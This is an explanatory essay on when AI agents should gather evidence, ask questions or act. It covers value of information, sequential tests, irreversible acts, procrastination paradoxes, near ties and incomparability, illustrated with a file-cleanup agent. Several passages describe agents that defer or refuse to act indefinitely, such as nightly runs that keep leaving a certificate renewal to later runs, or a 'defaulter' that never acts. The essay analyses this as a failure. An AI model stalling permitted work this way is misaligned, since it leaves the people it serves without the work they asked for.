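Gathering evidence must not change what the agent is examining. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and tests it by lighting it, which uses it up. An agent that opens every file in a folder to check for recent use could similarly reset the dates on which people last opened them. Bradley and Steele add that some knowledge spoils the outcome directly, as when a friend tells you how a novel ends.

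More evidence is worth waiting for only if the agent also expects to use it well. Someone who knows that they panic at bad test results may have a reason not to take the test. Similarly, an AI agent that tends to stop following its instructions when it reads a long document may have a reason not to read one.

The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the news would be that the agent had chosen it. In Newcomb's problem, a fairly reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take a visible $1,000 as well. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box. Skyrms points out that a follower of the theory would nevertheless refuse a free look inside before choosing. After looking, they would take the $1,000 too, whatever they saw, and being someone who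 does that is a sign that the box is empty.

Agents that use a range of probabilities, as in Hill's theory, face a more practical problem. Bradley and Steele describe two urns, X and Y, with 10 marbles in each. Ten of the 20 marbles are black and ten are white, but you don't know how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. You can bet on black, to win 3 or lose 1. However the marbles are divided, black has a probability of 0.5, so the bet has an expected value of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

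Before you decide, you can find out for free which urn the coin toss selected. If it was X, you have no idea how many of its marbles are black, so your probability for black goes from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The bet's expected value then ranges from −1 to 3, and the same happens if it was Y. An agent that judges bets by their worst-case expected value will refuse the bet either way and get 0. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 1 to avoid finding out which urn was selected.

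Bradley and Steele think it can be rational to hold a range of probabilities, but not to pay to avoid free evidence. They prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another is better under every probability in the range. This rule never requires the agent to pay to avoid evidence, though it sometimes allows it. A defender of single probabilities can reply that the problem never arises for someone who keeps a credence of 0.5 in black after learning which urn it is, since they will take the bet either way. The urns also show that going by the worst case isn't always easier to defend, since an agent acting for a client would find it hard to justify having paid not to know something.

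### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

An agent that gathers evidence piece by piece also needs a rule for when to stop. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) proposed one for deciding between two hypotheses without fixing the number of observations in advance.

After each observation, the agent calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of everything it has seen if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same observations if the second is true. Let α be the acceptable chance of choosing the first hypothesis when the second is true, and β the acceptable chance of the opposite error. The agent accepts the first hypothesis when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, accepts the second when it falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise makes another observation. If α and β are both 5 percent, the limits are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 0.05/0.95 = 1/19.

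Suppose an agent has to decide whether a list of addresses is bad, with 30 percent wrong, or good, with 10 percent wrong. It checks addresses at random and tracks the likelihood ratio of bad to good, which starts at 1. Each wrong address multiplies the ratio by 0.30/0.10 = 3, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. If the first three addresses are wrong, the ratio reaches 27 and the agent can reject the list. If the first twelve are correct, the ratio falls below 1/19 and the agent can accept the list.

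The test needs about 23 checks on average if the list is good and 17 if it is bad, using the approximations in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*. The true averages are slightly higher because the ratio usually jumps past a limit rather than landing exactly on it. A test with the number of checks fixed in advance would need 41 to keep both error rates within 5 percent. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates as low as Wald's test needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

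The test compares only two hypotheses. If 20 percent of the addresses are wrong, it will still end by classifying the list as good or bad, with no indication that neither description fits.

The limits in Wald's test also don't depend on what the agent believed beforehand. A clean access log is 1/0.2 = 5 times as likely if the folder is unused as if it is in use. That is well short of 19, so the agent would keep gathering evidence under Wald's test. But the agent started with odds of 9 to 1 that nobody used the folder. The log raises those odds to 45 to 1, above the 19 to 1 that deletion requires. Wald's limits therefore suit an agent that has to keep its error rates low without relying on its starting credence. An agent with good reasons for its starting credence can often stop sooner.

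### Acts that can't be undone

Sometimes an agent can't gather more evidence but knows that more will arrive with time. Two 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argued that this is a reason to delay irreversible acts.

Suppose a government is considering a dam that would flood a valley. The dam would be worth 5 in each of the next two decades. The untouched valley is worth 4 in the first decade. Its value in the second depends on whether a plant that grows there turns out to have medical uses, which has probability 0.3. The valley will be worth 12 if the plant does and 1 if it doesn't, for an average of 4.3. The government will know whether the plant has medical uses by the end of the first decade.

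| Plan | First decade | Second decade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Never build | 4 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| Build in ten years, whatever happens | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Wait, then decide | 4 | 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 5 = 7.1 | 11.1 |

A government that compared only the first three plans would build now. But if it waits, it can keep the valley when that turns out to be worth 12 and build the dam when it doesn't. This flexibility is worth 11.1 − 9 = 2.1, which economists call the quasi-option value of waiting. The example uses plain averages, so this value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

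If the government could remove the dam and restore the valley for nothing, it should build now. It would get 5 in the first decade and could still choose whether to keep the dam in the second, for a total of 12.1. Waiting also helps only if the evidence will arrive while the valley is left alone. If the only way to learn about the plant were to start clearing the valley, the government would learn nothing by waiting.

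The same argument favors acting sooner when delay causes the permanent damage. By waiting, the homeowner with the damp ceiling keeps other options open but loses a sound joist. In climate policy, acting and waiting both do lasting damage, because a country can't easily recover the money it spends on a power station or the carbon dioxide it releases while it decides.

In the folder example, waiting can also do lasting harm. If the owner won't reply until morning and tonight's backup will fail for lack of space, a loss of 40, waiting for the answer is worth 9 − 40 = −31. Deleting the folder now is worth −10. Quarantine is still worth 7.6, because it moves the folder to another disk and so saves the backup. A reversible step is especially useful when both acting and waiting could do lasting harm.

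### Agents that price their questions

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns these calculations into a method for LLM agents. Before each step, the agent either asks the user a question or commits to an action. It lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible answers and how each would change those probabilities, then calculates how much the answer would improve its action on average. It subtracts a fixed penalty for asking and picks the question with the highest net value. If no question has a net value above zero, it commits to an action.

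The researchers tested the new method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old models. The tasks included guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, and shopping from a vague request. The main alternative kept asking questions until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, which the researchers tuned separately for each task and cost. The new method needed no tuning and matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

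The method adjusts to the stakes, which a single confidence threshold can't do. Diagnosing a patient correctly was worth 10 and identifying an animal correctly was worth 1, while the penalty for each question was the same in both tasks. In a case study, the agent kept asking about the patient for several rounds after the threshold method had stopped.

The method did worse when questions were expensive. The table shows average scores for Gemini on the animal and disease tasks together.

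| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best tuned rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

In the last row, the best competing method asked no questions. An agent that correctly calculated the value of each question should do at least as well on average, so the model probably overestimated what it would learn by asking. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

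An agent that looks only one question ahead can also ask too few questions. Suppose 100 animals are equally likely, a correct guess earns 1 point, and each question deducts 0.05. A question that halves the list raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 to 2 percent. This adds only 0.01 to the expected score, so the agent would guess immediately. But seven such questions would identify the animal for a total deduction of 0.35, a net gain of 0.64 over guessing immediately. An agent can avoid this mistake by evaluating a series of questions as a whole, though the number of possible series grows quickly with their length.

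### Asking about the facts that matter

In these experiments, the agent chose from questions the researchers supplied. *From Questions to Decisions* uses a set of 43 planning tasks, *Ask2Decide*, to test whether agents can work out for themselves what to ask.

In one task, an agent plans shared rides for two vehicles. In the records, vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40. Only the person in charge knows that it has to return by 10:00 today, and this earlier deadline changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 also has to return early, by 10:40. The researchers call this second fact a twin of the first because it sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan.

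A program measures how much each missing fact matters by solving the planning problem exactly. It finds the plan that does least badly across both cases, with the fact and without it, and scores the fact by how far that plan can fall short of the best one. If one plan is best in both cases, the score is zero.

A fact can be bad news and still not be worth waiting for, because it doesn't change the best decision. In a candy-blending task, an updated price for glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe the same, so there was no point in asking about it. An updated price for maltose does change the best recipe, so it was worth asking about.

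The score also depends on what else the agent knows. In the ride task, a 25-minute limit on each passenger's travel time makes no difference to an agent that knows only the records. Once the agent learns the other missing facts, overlooking the limit could leave its plan 14 percent worse than the best one. An agent that valued each question separately at the start would never ask about the limit.

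When the four models had to ask for the missing facts, their first plans usually failed. The next table shows what share of each kind of fact the models learned before submitting a first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | Facts that change the plan | Twins | Facts that change the plan, largest tasks | Twins, largest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 37% | 39% |
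| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 26% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 31% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | – | – |

The three models that regularly asked questions learned the useful facts only 5 to 11 points more often than the useless ones, and those gaps are uncertain because there were only 43 tasks. On the 17 tasks in the last two columns, the models learned the useful facts no more often than the useless ones, although GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there, more than on the smaller tasks.

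The test is harder than real office work in one respect, because the simulated person in charge answers only questions about particular things. Asking "any other constraints?" gets no useful reply, whereas a real colleague might mention the vehicle at once. This makes the high failure rates less surprising, but it doesn't explain why the models asked about twins so often. The models could run a solver, and *From Questions to Decisions* suggests using one to rank the questions. An agent could solve the ride problem with vehicle 1 due back an hour earlier, see that its plan fails, and ask about vehicle 1.

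### Asking early enough

An agent can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from a task's instructions and gave it to the agent partway through. They did this in more than 6,000 runs, using 84 tasks and four models. The agents couldn't ask for the information, so the experiment measures how much an answer helps at each point, not whether an agent would think to ask.

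The table gives results for two sets of tasks. In *MCP-Atlas*, agents use software tools, and in *SWE-Bench Pro*, they repair code. The missing information was either the goal of the task or an input, such as which data to use. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which a model succeeded at least once in three tries.

| Missing information | Never given | At 10% of the task | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Given at the start |
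|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Input, tool use | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, code repair | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Input, code repair | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal after 10 percent of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but after 30 percent most of the benefit was gone. Gulati and colleagues attribute this loss to how much of the work already depends on the missing fact. If the agent can't undo its actions and half of them rested on a wrong guess, a correction has at most half the value it would have had at the start.

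Their figures don't support, in general, their further conclusion that an answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer. In the code-repair tasks, learning the goal or the input at 90 percent still helped considerably. The clearest harm is the drop from 33 to 25 percent for inputs in the tool-use tasks, but that is about two cases out of 28 and could be chance. A third set of tasks, from a simulated company, was so hard that agents succeeded on at most 29 percent even with full instructions, so it provides little evidence about timing.

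The two sets of tasks may differ because agents can correct their work more easily in one than in the other. A programmer can usually rewrite code, whereas an agent with only 6 to 20 tool calls may have already used most of them. But some of the code repairs took a single action, so all five times fell at the same point. This would make timing appear to matter less than it does.

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues ran three models through 100 sessions each and let them ask for missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. The tool-use results suggest that when the missing information is the goal, even the two models that asked did so too late.

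### Acting to get better evidence

Asking is only one way to get evidence. In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu and colleagues borrow the term "epistemic action" from cognitive science for anything an agent does to better understand a situation before choosing. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube may turn the whole cube over to see the back. This doesn't bring the puzzle closer to a solution, but it makes the next move easier to choose. An agent that could see only one face couldn't work out the colours on the others by thinking harder.

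Liu and colleagues propose that an agent compare each such action with committing now, and take the one with the highest expected value after costs. They point out that this rule can only rank the actions available to the agent. If its designers gave it only a search tool, it will choose the best search, even when it would learn more by changing one thing and seeing what happens. Their paper reports no experiments, but the folder gives their argument some support, because an agent that could only read logs would never learn about a program that leaves no entries.

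Quarantine can reveal such a program, because the program will fail when its files are gone. If a folder in use has a 90 percent chance of drawing a complaint within 30 days, a month without complaints raises the agent's credence that nobody uses it from 0.90 to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.10 × 0.1), or about 0.989. The agent then has enough evidence to delete the folder, and it got that evidence through a reversible step.

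## How an agent can end up never acting

An agent that quarantines a folder for a month has a good reason to wait, because it will learn whether anyone complains. But an agent can put off acting forever even when it expects to learn nothing from waiting. Several kinds of reasoning lead to this, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### When waiting always looks better

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints a puzzle the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. Most fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. The puzzle is when its owner should drink it.

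Suppose a bottle of wine is worth 10 today and gains 1 each year, and its owner will live forever. In any year, she would do better to wait until the next one. But if she always waits, she never drinks the wine and gets 0, less than she would have got by drinking it at any time.

An ordinary owner usually avoids waiting forever because she can run out of time. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that she dies or the bottle breaks. If the wine is now worth *q* and gains one unit of value a year, waiting a year is worth 0.95 × (*q* + 1), which is more than *q* only while *q* is below 19. She should therefore drink it after nine years. But a risk like this isn't always enough to make her stop waiting. If the wine improved by 6 percent a year instead, waiting a year would be worth 0.95 × 1.06*q*, or about 1.007*q*, so on average she would always gain by waiting another year.

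Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne discuss a similar puzzle in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003). God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. The next evening God offers two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and so on. The man always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell. They point out that he judges each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

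The owner of the wine makes the same mistake if she compares drinking it now with drinking it next year. If she will reason the same way next year, her real alternative to drinking it now is never drinking it, so she should open the bottle. But this answer isn't stable either, because if she expects to open the bottle next year for that reason, she would do better to wait until then.

### Binding oneself

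Thinking ahead doesn't always help. In another of their puzzles, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he soon finishes. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) gives the pieces values of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. If Eve takes infinitely many pieces, she has to leave Eden and loses 10.

Suppose Eve is sure that taking one piece won't affect what she does about the others. Taking the first piece leaves her better off by 1/2 whatever else she does, because one more piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing them all.

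Arntzenius and his colleagues accept that each of Eve's choices is rational. They think she suffers because she can't bind herself, that is, commit irrevocably to a plan such as taking the first million pieces and no more. People have long known that binding helps those who expect their values to change, like Ulysses sailing toward the Sirens, but Eve needs it even though her values never change.

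Meacham thinks this defence of standard decision theory is inadequate. It shows only that Eve would be fine in a different situation, one where she could bind herself. The defence would work if no rule could help an agent that can't bind itself, but some rules can. Under one of them, which he calls cohesive decision theory, the agent evaluates complete strategies using the credences and utilities it started with, then does what the best strategy prescribes. If no strategy is best, it may use any whose value is close enough to the upper limit. Taking the first 20 pieces and then stopping is worth just under 1, so Eve may do that.

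The rule permits Eve to stop but doesn't require it. For every piece, some good strategy includes taking it, so to stop she must also keep to the strategy she chose. Even so, Meacham's criticism is a good one for designers of agents, because they can choose an agent's decision rule. They can often bind the agent to its strategy too, for example with a timer that carries out a planned action unless someone cancels it.

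An agent can delay forever even without infinite apples. In *Rational procrastination*, Schwarz describes Professor Procrastinate, who has to make an important phone call but values present pleasure above future pleasure. Suppose he loses 6 units of pleasure if he calls today and 1 more for each day he delays, and he counts tomorrow's pleasure at half of today's. If he calls today he loses 6, while if he calls tomorrow he seems to lose only 3.5. Tomorrow he will compare 7 with 4 and put it off again. Unlike Eve, he would call today if he gave every day equal weight.

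### Leaving it to a later self

An agent may also wait because it trusts its later self to act. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call one form of this the procrastination paradox. An agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will face the same choice at the next step with the same program. It reasons as follows.

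1. Suppose I don't press the button now.
2. At the next step, I will either press it or have found an argument that I will press it later.
3. In both cases, I will press it eventually.
4. So I don't need to press it now.

Since every step is the same, the agent never presses the button.

The mistake is easy to miss because each step supports the one before it. But the chain has no base case, a step at which the agent presses the button. If there were a last step, the agent would have to press the button then, so it could safely wait until that point. Without a last step, the agent always leaves the job to the next step and never presses the button.

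Step 2 assumes that whatever the later self proves is true. This is a problem even though the later self runs the same program. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this claim is provable in this system, it is true" can also prove the claim. If the agent's system can prove that statement for every claim, it can prove anything, including falsehoods.

The simplest remedy is to withhold that trust. An agent that uses only ordinary set theory can't show that leaving the button to its later self is safe, so it presses the button. But it also can't approve harmless improvements to its own program, because it can't show that the improved version will reason correctly. Fallenstein and Soares want a solution that avoids both problems, and they describe two partial ones.

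One is a ladder of formal systems, each of which trusts only the system below it. An agent that starts on the seventh rung can hand over to a later self seven times. They find this unsatisfactory for an agent meant to improve itself indefinitely, but it seems sensible for an ordinary task, since it limits the agent to seven postponements.

The other lets the agent trust an endless series of successors, but only about claims that a finite stretch of events could refute, such as "the agent never does any damage". The claim that someone will eventually press the button can't be refuted this way, because however long nobody has pressed it, someone still could. It also uses discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. If each step of delay multiplies the value of pressing the button by 0.99, pressing it now is worth 1 and pressing it one step later is worth 0.99, so waiting is no longer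 as good.

Reasoning with probabilities instead of proofs doesn't automatically help, and Fallenstein and Soares report that one such system ran into almost the same paradox. A little doubt about all the later versions together can help. If an agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that none of them will ever press the button, it values waiting at 0.99 and pressing now at 1, so it presses now. If each later version instead had an independent 50 percent chance of pressing it, one of them almost certainly would. But copies of one program are likely to fail for the same reason, so an agent shouldn't treat their chances as independent.

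Suppose a maintenance agent runs every night and sees that a website's security certificate needs renewing. It leaves the job to the next night's run because that run will have the same instructions. Every run can defer the job for the same reason until the certificate expires. If the agent logs that "a later run will handle it", it should name the run that has to do the work.

### Near ties

In the old philosophical example named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, an ass starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) argues that the difficulty is real and comes from physics. If a decision has separate possible outcomes but depends on an input that can vary continuously, it cannot be guaranteed to finish within any fixed time limit.

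The ass starts at position *x*, between one bale at 0 and the other at 1, and after *t* seconds it is at position A(*x*). If it starts at a bale, it stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that a small enough change in the starting position makes only a small change in the later one. A(*x*) therefore can't jump from 0 to 1 as *x* increases, so for some range of starting positions the ass is still between the bales after *t* seconds. This is true for any *t*, including one long enough for the ass to starve.

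A driver at a railway crossing without a barrier faces a more dangerous version of this problem. If the driver arrives early enough, the car crosses before the train. If the train has already reached the crossing, the driver waits. By the same argument, some arrival times in between leave the car on the track when the train comes. Lamport pictures the driver starting across, hesitating, and switching between the brake and the accelerator.

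A rule that the driver should stop whenever he can't decide doesn't remove the problem, because he then has to decide whether he can decide, and that question has its own borderline cases. Random disturbances don't remove it either. They make it practically impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge deliberately, but they may also keep a ball on the edge when it was about to fall.

Engineers met the problem when computers had to check for signals from other devices. A circuit that outputs 0 volts for "no" and 5 volts for "yes" can output 2.5 volts if it reads a signal while the signal is changing. Some parts of the computer may then treat the result as "no" and others as "yes". Engineers give the circuit more time to settle, because in a well-designed circuit the chance that it hasn't settled falls exponentially with time. If that chance halves every nanosecond, 30 extra nanoseconds cut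 it by a factor of about a billion. The risk never reaches zero, but it becomes much smaller than the risk of other faults.

Lamport also suggests avoiding the decision where possible. A driver who can't tell which side of a tree to pass can brake first, and someone torn between chocolate and vanilla can have half of each. Lamport's argument shows that indecision of this kind can cause accidents, but it doesn't establish how often, and nobody knows.

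The principle is less of a problem for software that compares stored numbers, because checking whether 0.9501 is greater than 0.95 always gives an answer. If an LLM-based agent goes back and forth near a threshold, it is probably because it re-estimates its credence each time and gets 0.94, then 0.96. It could avoid this by keeping its first estimate unless new evidence arrives.

An agent whose credence is near the threshold loses little by deciding quickly. In the folder example, with a threshold of 0.95, deleting at a credence of 0.9501 has an expected utility only 0.02 higher than leaving the folder alone. However, the owner's answer is worth most near the threshold, so it is better to ask the owner than to keep weighing the same evidence.

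Sometimes the agent's own behaviour keeps changing the evidence. Meacham discusses a man in the desert between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each. Death is waiting for him in whichever city she predicted he would visit. As he walks toward Aleppo, he becomes more confident that she is there, so he turns back toward Damascus, and the same thing happens. If he follows causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about, he wanders for four hours. He then goes to the nearer city only because jackals will eat him if he is still outside at nightfall.

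### Deciding whether to deliberate

To avoid wasting time, an agent might first work out whether more thought is worthwhile. But that calculation also takes thought, so it seems the agent should first work out whether the calculation is worthwhile, and so on. If it must justify each stage before starting it, the agent never begins.

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed a way to choose without finding the best option. The agent sets a standard, called an aspiration level, and takes the first option that meets it. Simon later named this satisficing. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer of at least $300,000, without estimating every offer that could come later.

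A fixed standard can still keep the seller waiting forever if nobody will pay $300,000. Simon therefore let the aspiration level fall when good options are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find. If the seller lowers her price by $5,000 a week, she will eventually sell, provided somebody will pay an amount she would accept.

She can take the $300,000 from the price of a neighbour's house and the $5,000 from a habit that has worked before, then change either figure if it works badly. She doesn't need the best figures, and working them out would start the regress again.

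*Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, describes a more quantitative approach for computers. It treats each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's choice minus the loss from the delay. Suppose an agent prefers one supplier but thinks that another minute's comparison has a 20 percent chance of revealing that a second supplier is better by 5. The expected improvement is 0.2 × 5 = 1. If a minute's delay loses the agent 0.4, it should keep comparing. If the minute after that has only a 5 percent chance of revealing an improvement of 4, the expected improvement is 0.2, which is less than the loss, so the agent should stop and choose.

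Calculating those values perfectly would set off the same regress. Russell and Wefald instead used quick approximations, such as considering one computation at a time, and applied them to search in games. An agent that uses such an approximation can stop too soon when several computations would help only in combination, just as an agent that looks one question ahead can ask too few questions. But the approximation ends the regress because the agent applies it without first deliberating about it.

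*Upon Reflection, Ep. 16* describes how, in late 2025, companies including OpenAI let an AI system choose whether to answer a prompt quickly or reason for longer. This saves time only if making that choice takes little time.

An agent should also lower its standard of evidence in some cases. Jagga, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2021) argue in *Modeling procrastination as rational metareasoning about task effort* that it is rational to choose on less evidence when the evidence for every option is weak. If two restaurants have almost the same reviews, someone who insists on strong evidence that one is better could read reviews all evening. This doesn't justify deleting a folder on weak evidence, because deleting the wrong one could do serious harm.

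### When no option is clearly better

An agent with a range of probabilities, like the one for the folder of photos, may be unable to compare its options. In that case, Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, proposes that the agent keep doing what it was already doing unless an alternative has a higher expected utility under every probability in its range. He calls this inertia.

Inertia doesn't rule out every action. An agent with inertia wouldn't delete the photos, because over part of the range deleting them is worse than leaving them alone. But it would archive them, because archiving is better throughout the range.

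Inertia also prevents an agent from losing money by trading in a circle. If an agent can't compare three options and chooses among them arbitrarily, it might pay a small fee to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. It would then have A again, minus three fees. An agent with inertia refuses at least one of those swaps, because it pays for a swap only if the result is better under every probability.

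Bewley presents inertia as an extra assumption that a rational agent may adopt, partly because it makes life simpler, and not as a requirement of rationality. The status quo means carrying on with existing plans, which isn't always inaction. If an agent is already deleting folders on a schedule when somebody suggests stopping, an agent that follows the inertia assumption will keep deleting unless stopping is clearly better.

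Incomparability might be very common. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni argues from three premises that it affects anyone who tries to do the most good for everyone, across all places and times.

- To prefer one action to another on these grounds, we would need to expect that an ideally informed and reasonable version of ourselves would judge its total consequences to be better.
- If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we can't tell how that ideal self would compare the two.
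- Our understanding is that coarse, because we are unaware of so much that could follow from anything we do.

If all three premises are true, impartial concern for others never favours one option over another. The third premise is the hardest to establish. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear how coarse someone's understanding must be before they can no longer trust a best guess. The argument is more convincing about the effects a charity donation will have in a million years than about whether someone will need a folder next week.

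### Turning down a sure gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent never has a range of probabilities. He imagines offering someone two bets on whether it will rain, one right after the other. She knows about both in advance, learns nothing in between, and cares only about money.

| | It rains | It doesn't rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
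| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

If her probability of rain is *p*, the expected value in dollars is 15 − 25*p* for bet A and 25*p* − 10 for bet B. If *p* ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. She can't say that either bet is better than not betting, so many of the rules philosophers have proposed allow her to refuse both. Inertia applied to one bet at a time would make her refuse both. Refusing both is absurd, because she would gain $5 whatever the weather if she took both.

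She could use the middle of her range, 0.45, and accept both bets. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, it is odd for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains to be worth exactly $45.

Another response is to have the agent choose a plan for both bets instead of judging them separately. Bewley's theory already does this for choices she can foresee, and no sensible plan includes refusing both. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Grilo, 2026) summarizes Elga's reply. Suppose a woman called Sally has refused bet A and is considering bet B. Her beliefs and the money at stake are the same as if nobody had ever mentioned bet A. Since money is all she cares about, Elga thinks rationality can't require her to accept bet B in one situation but not the other.

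In the discussion below Grilo's post, Michael St Jules suggests that Sally should accept bet A to avoid refusing both bets, since if she refuses A, she may also refuse bet B. She only needs to think ahead, without committing to anything.

This seems a good answer when an agent knows what choices are coming. It also suggests that Elga's bets are less of a problem for ranges of probabilities than for judging each choice on its own. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) also defend ranges and argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Jake Chandler likewise thinks Elga hasn't proved his case.

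### The learning trap

An agent that refuses every uncertain option may lose more than $5, because it may never find out which options are good. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), a reply to DiGiovanni, tests this with a simulation. According to a note at the end, the AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the whole essay and the code, and dan.pandori reproduced the results.

For each choice, a simulated agent either tries one of ten projects or does nothing, which is worth 0. The projects' true values come from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about half do harm. Each time an agent tries a project, it gets a noisy report of that project's value. Each agent makes 500 choices in each of 300 runs.

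| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Uses exact probabilities and tries projects that look promising | 661 |
| Free picker | Uses a range, and picks at random among options that no other option clearly beats | 670 |
| Defaulter | Uses the same range, and acts only if a project is better than nothing in the worst case | 0 |
| Random | Always picks a project at random | About 0 |

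The free picker starts with 11 options it can't rank and has fewer than two left on average after 100 choices. An agent that knew the best project from the start would average about 769, and the free picker gets 87 percent of that. The difference between the precise agent and the free picker could be due to chance. The defaulter doesn't act in any run, because its estimates begin with a worst case of −1.5 for every project and it needs to act to improve them.

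The defaulter's result follows from the rule and the starting range, so it didn't need a simulation. The other results depend on several favourable assumptions. Every trial gives an honest report of the project's whole value. A bad project does little harm and the agent can drop it immediately, so no single trial is a disaster. The projects' values never change. Most importantly, an agent can learn about a project only by trying it. An agent unsure about a folder can read a log, so even a very cautious one might escape the trap of never acting.

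A second simulation in the essay removes feedback. An agent chooses once between two actions, one exactly as harmful as the other is beneficial, and never sees the result. In 200,000 trials, acting on an arbitrary best guess did no better than tossing a coin. According to the essay, DiGiovanni's argument does hold in such cases.

In the third model, an agent can stay in a familiar field, worth 1 per step, or try an unfamiliar one. If the new field is good, it is worth 2 per step. If it isn't, the first contact does 50 units of harm and the agent goes back. Over 500 steps, exploring gains 500 if the field is good and loses 51 if it isn't, 50 from the harm and 1 from the lost step. So exploring is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 51/551, or about 9 percent. Over 10 steps, the chance would have to be above 51/61, or about 84 percent.

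An agent with 500 steps whose probability of success ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 would prefer to explore at every probability in that range. Although it can't rank the projects themselves, it can rank the policy of trying one and then adapting above never trying.

DiGiovanni replied below the essay that he had never recommended inaction. On his view, impartial concern for others doesn't favor doing nothing over any other option, and people may choose on other grounds. He also objected that learning some new considerations is much easier than learning all those that determine whether an action does good overall. Finally, we don't know how long we have, and if 500 steps might really be 10, exploring is no longer better throughout the range.

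These replies are strong for the very distant future, where nobody will report the total results. They matter much less for an agent that manages files, since it will hear about most of its mistakes within weeks. For that agent, the simulation is a good reason not to treat "I can't tell which is better" as "do nothing".

### Comparing the remedies

A remedy for one cause of inaction may not work for another. For instance, a deadline gives the owner of the EverBetter wine a best date to drink it, but it doesn't help an agent decide which of two incomparable options to choose.

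| Remedy | What it blocks | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Waiting for something ever better; leaving the job to a later self | The agent can extend it, or reach it with no idea what to choose |
| Budget for thinking or asking | The deliberation regress; repeated weighing of a near tie | It may run out before the agent can compare its options |
| Default action | Near ties and incomparability | If the default is to do nothing, the agent may never learn |
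| Small trial | Incomparability caused by a lack of evidence | Results never arrive, or one trial can do lasting harm |
| Judging policies instead of single acts | The EverBetter wine, the button, and refusing both of Elga's bets | There may be no best policy, or the agent may not follow it |

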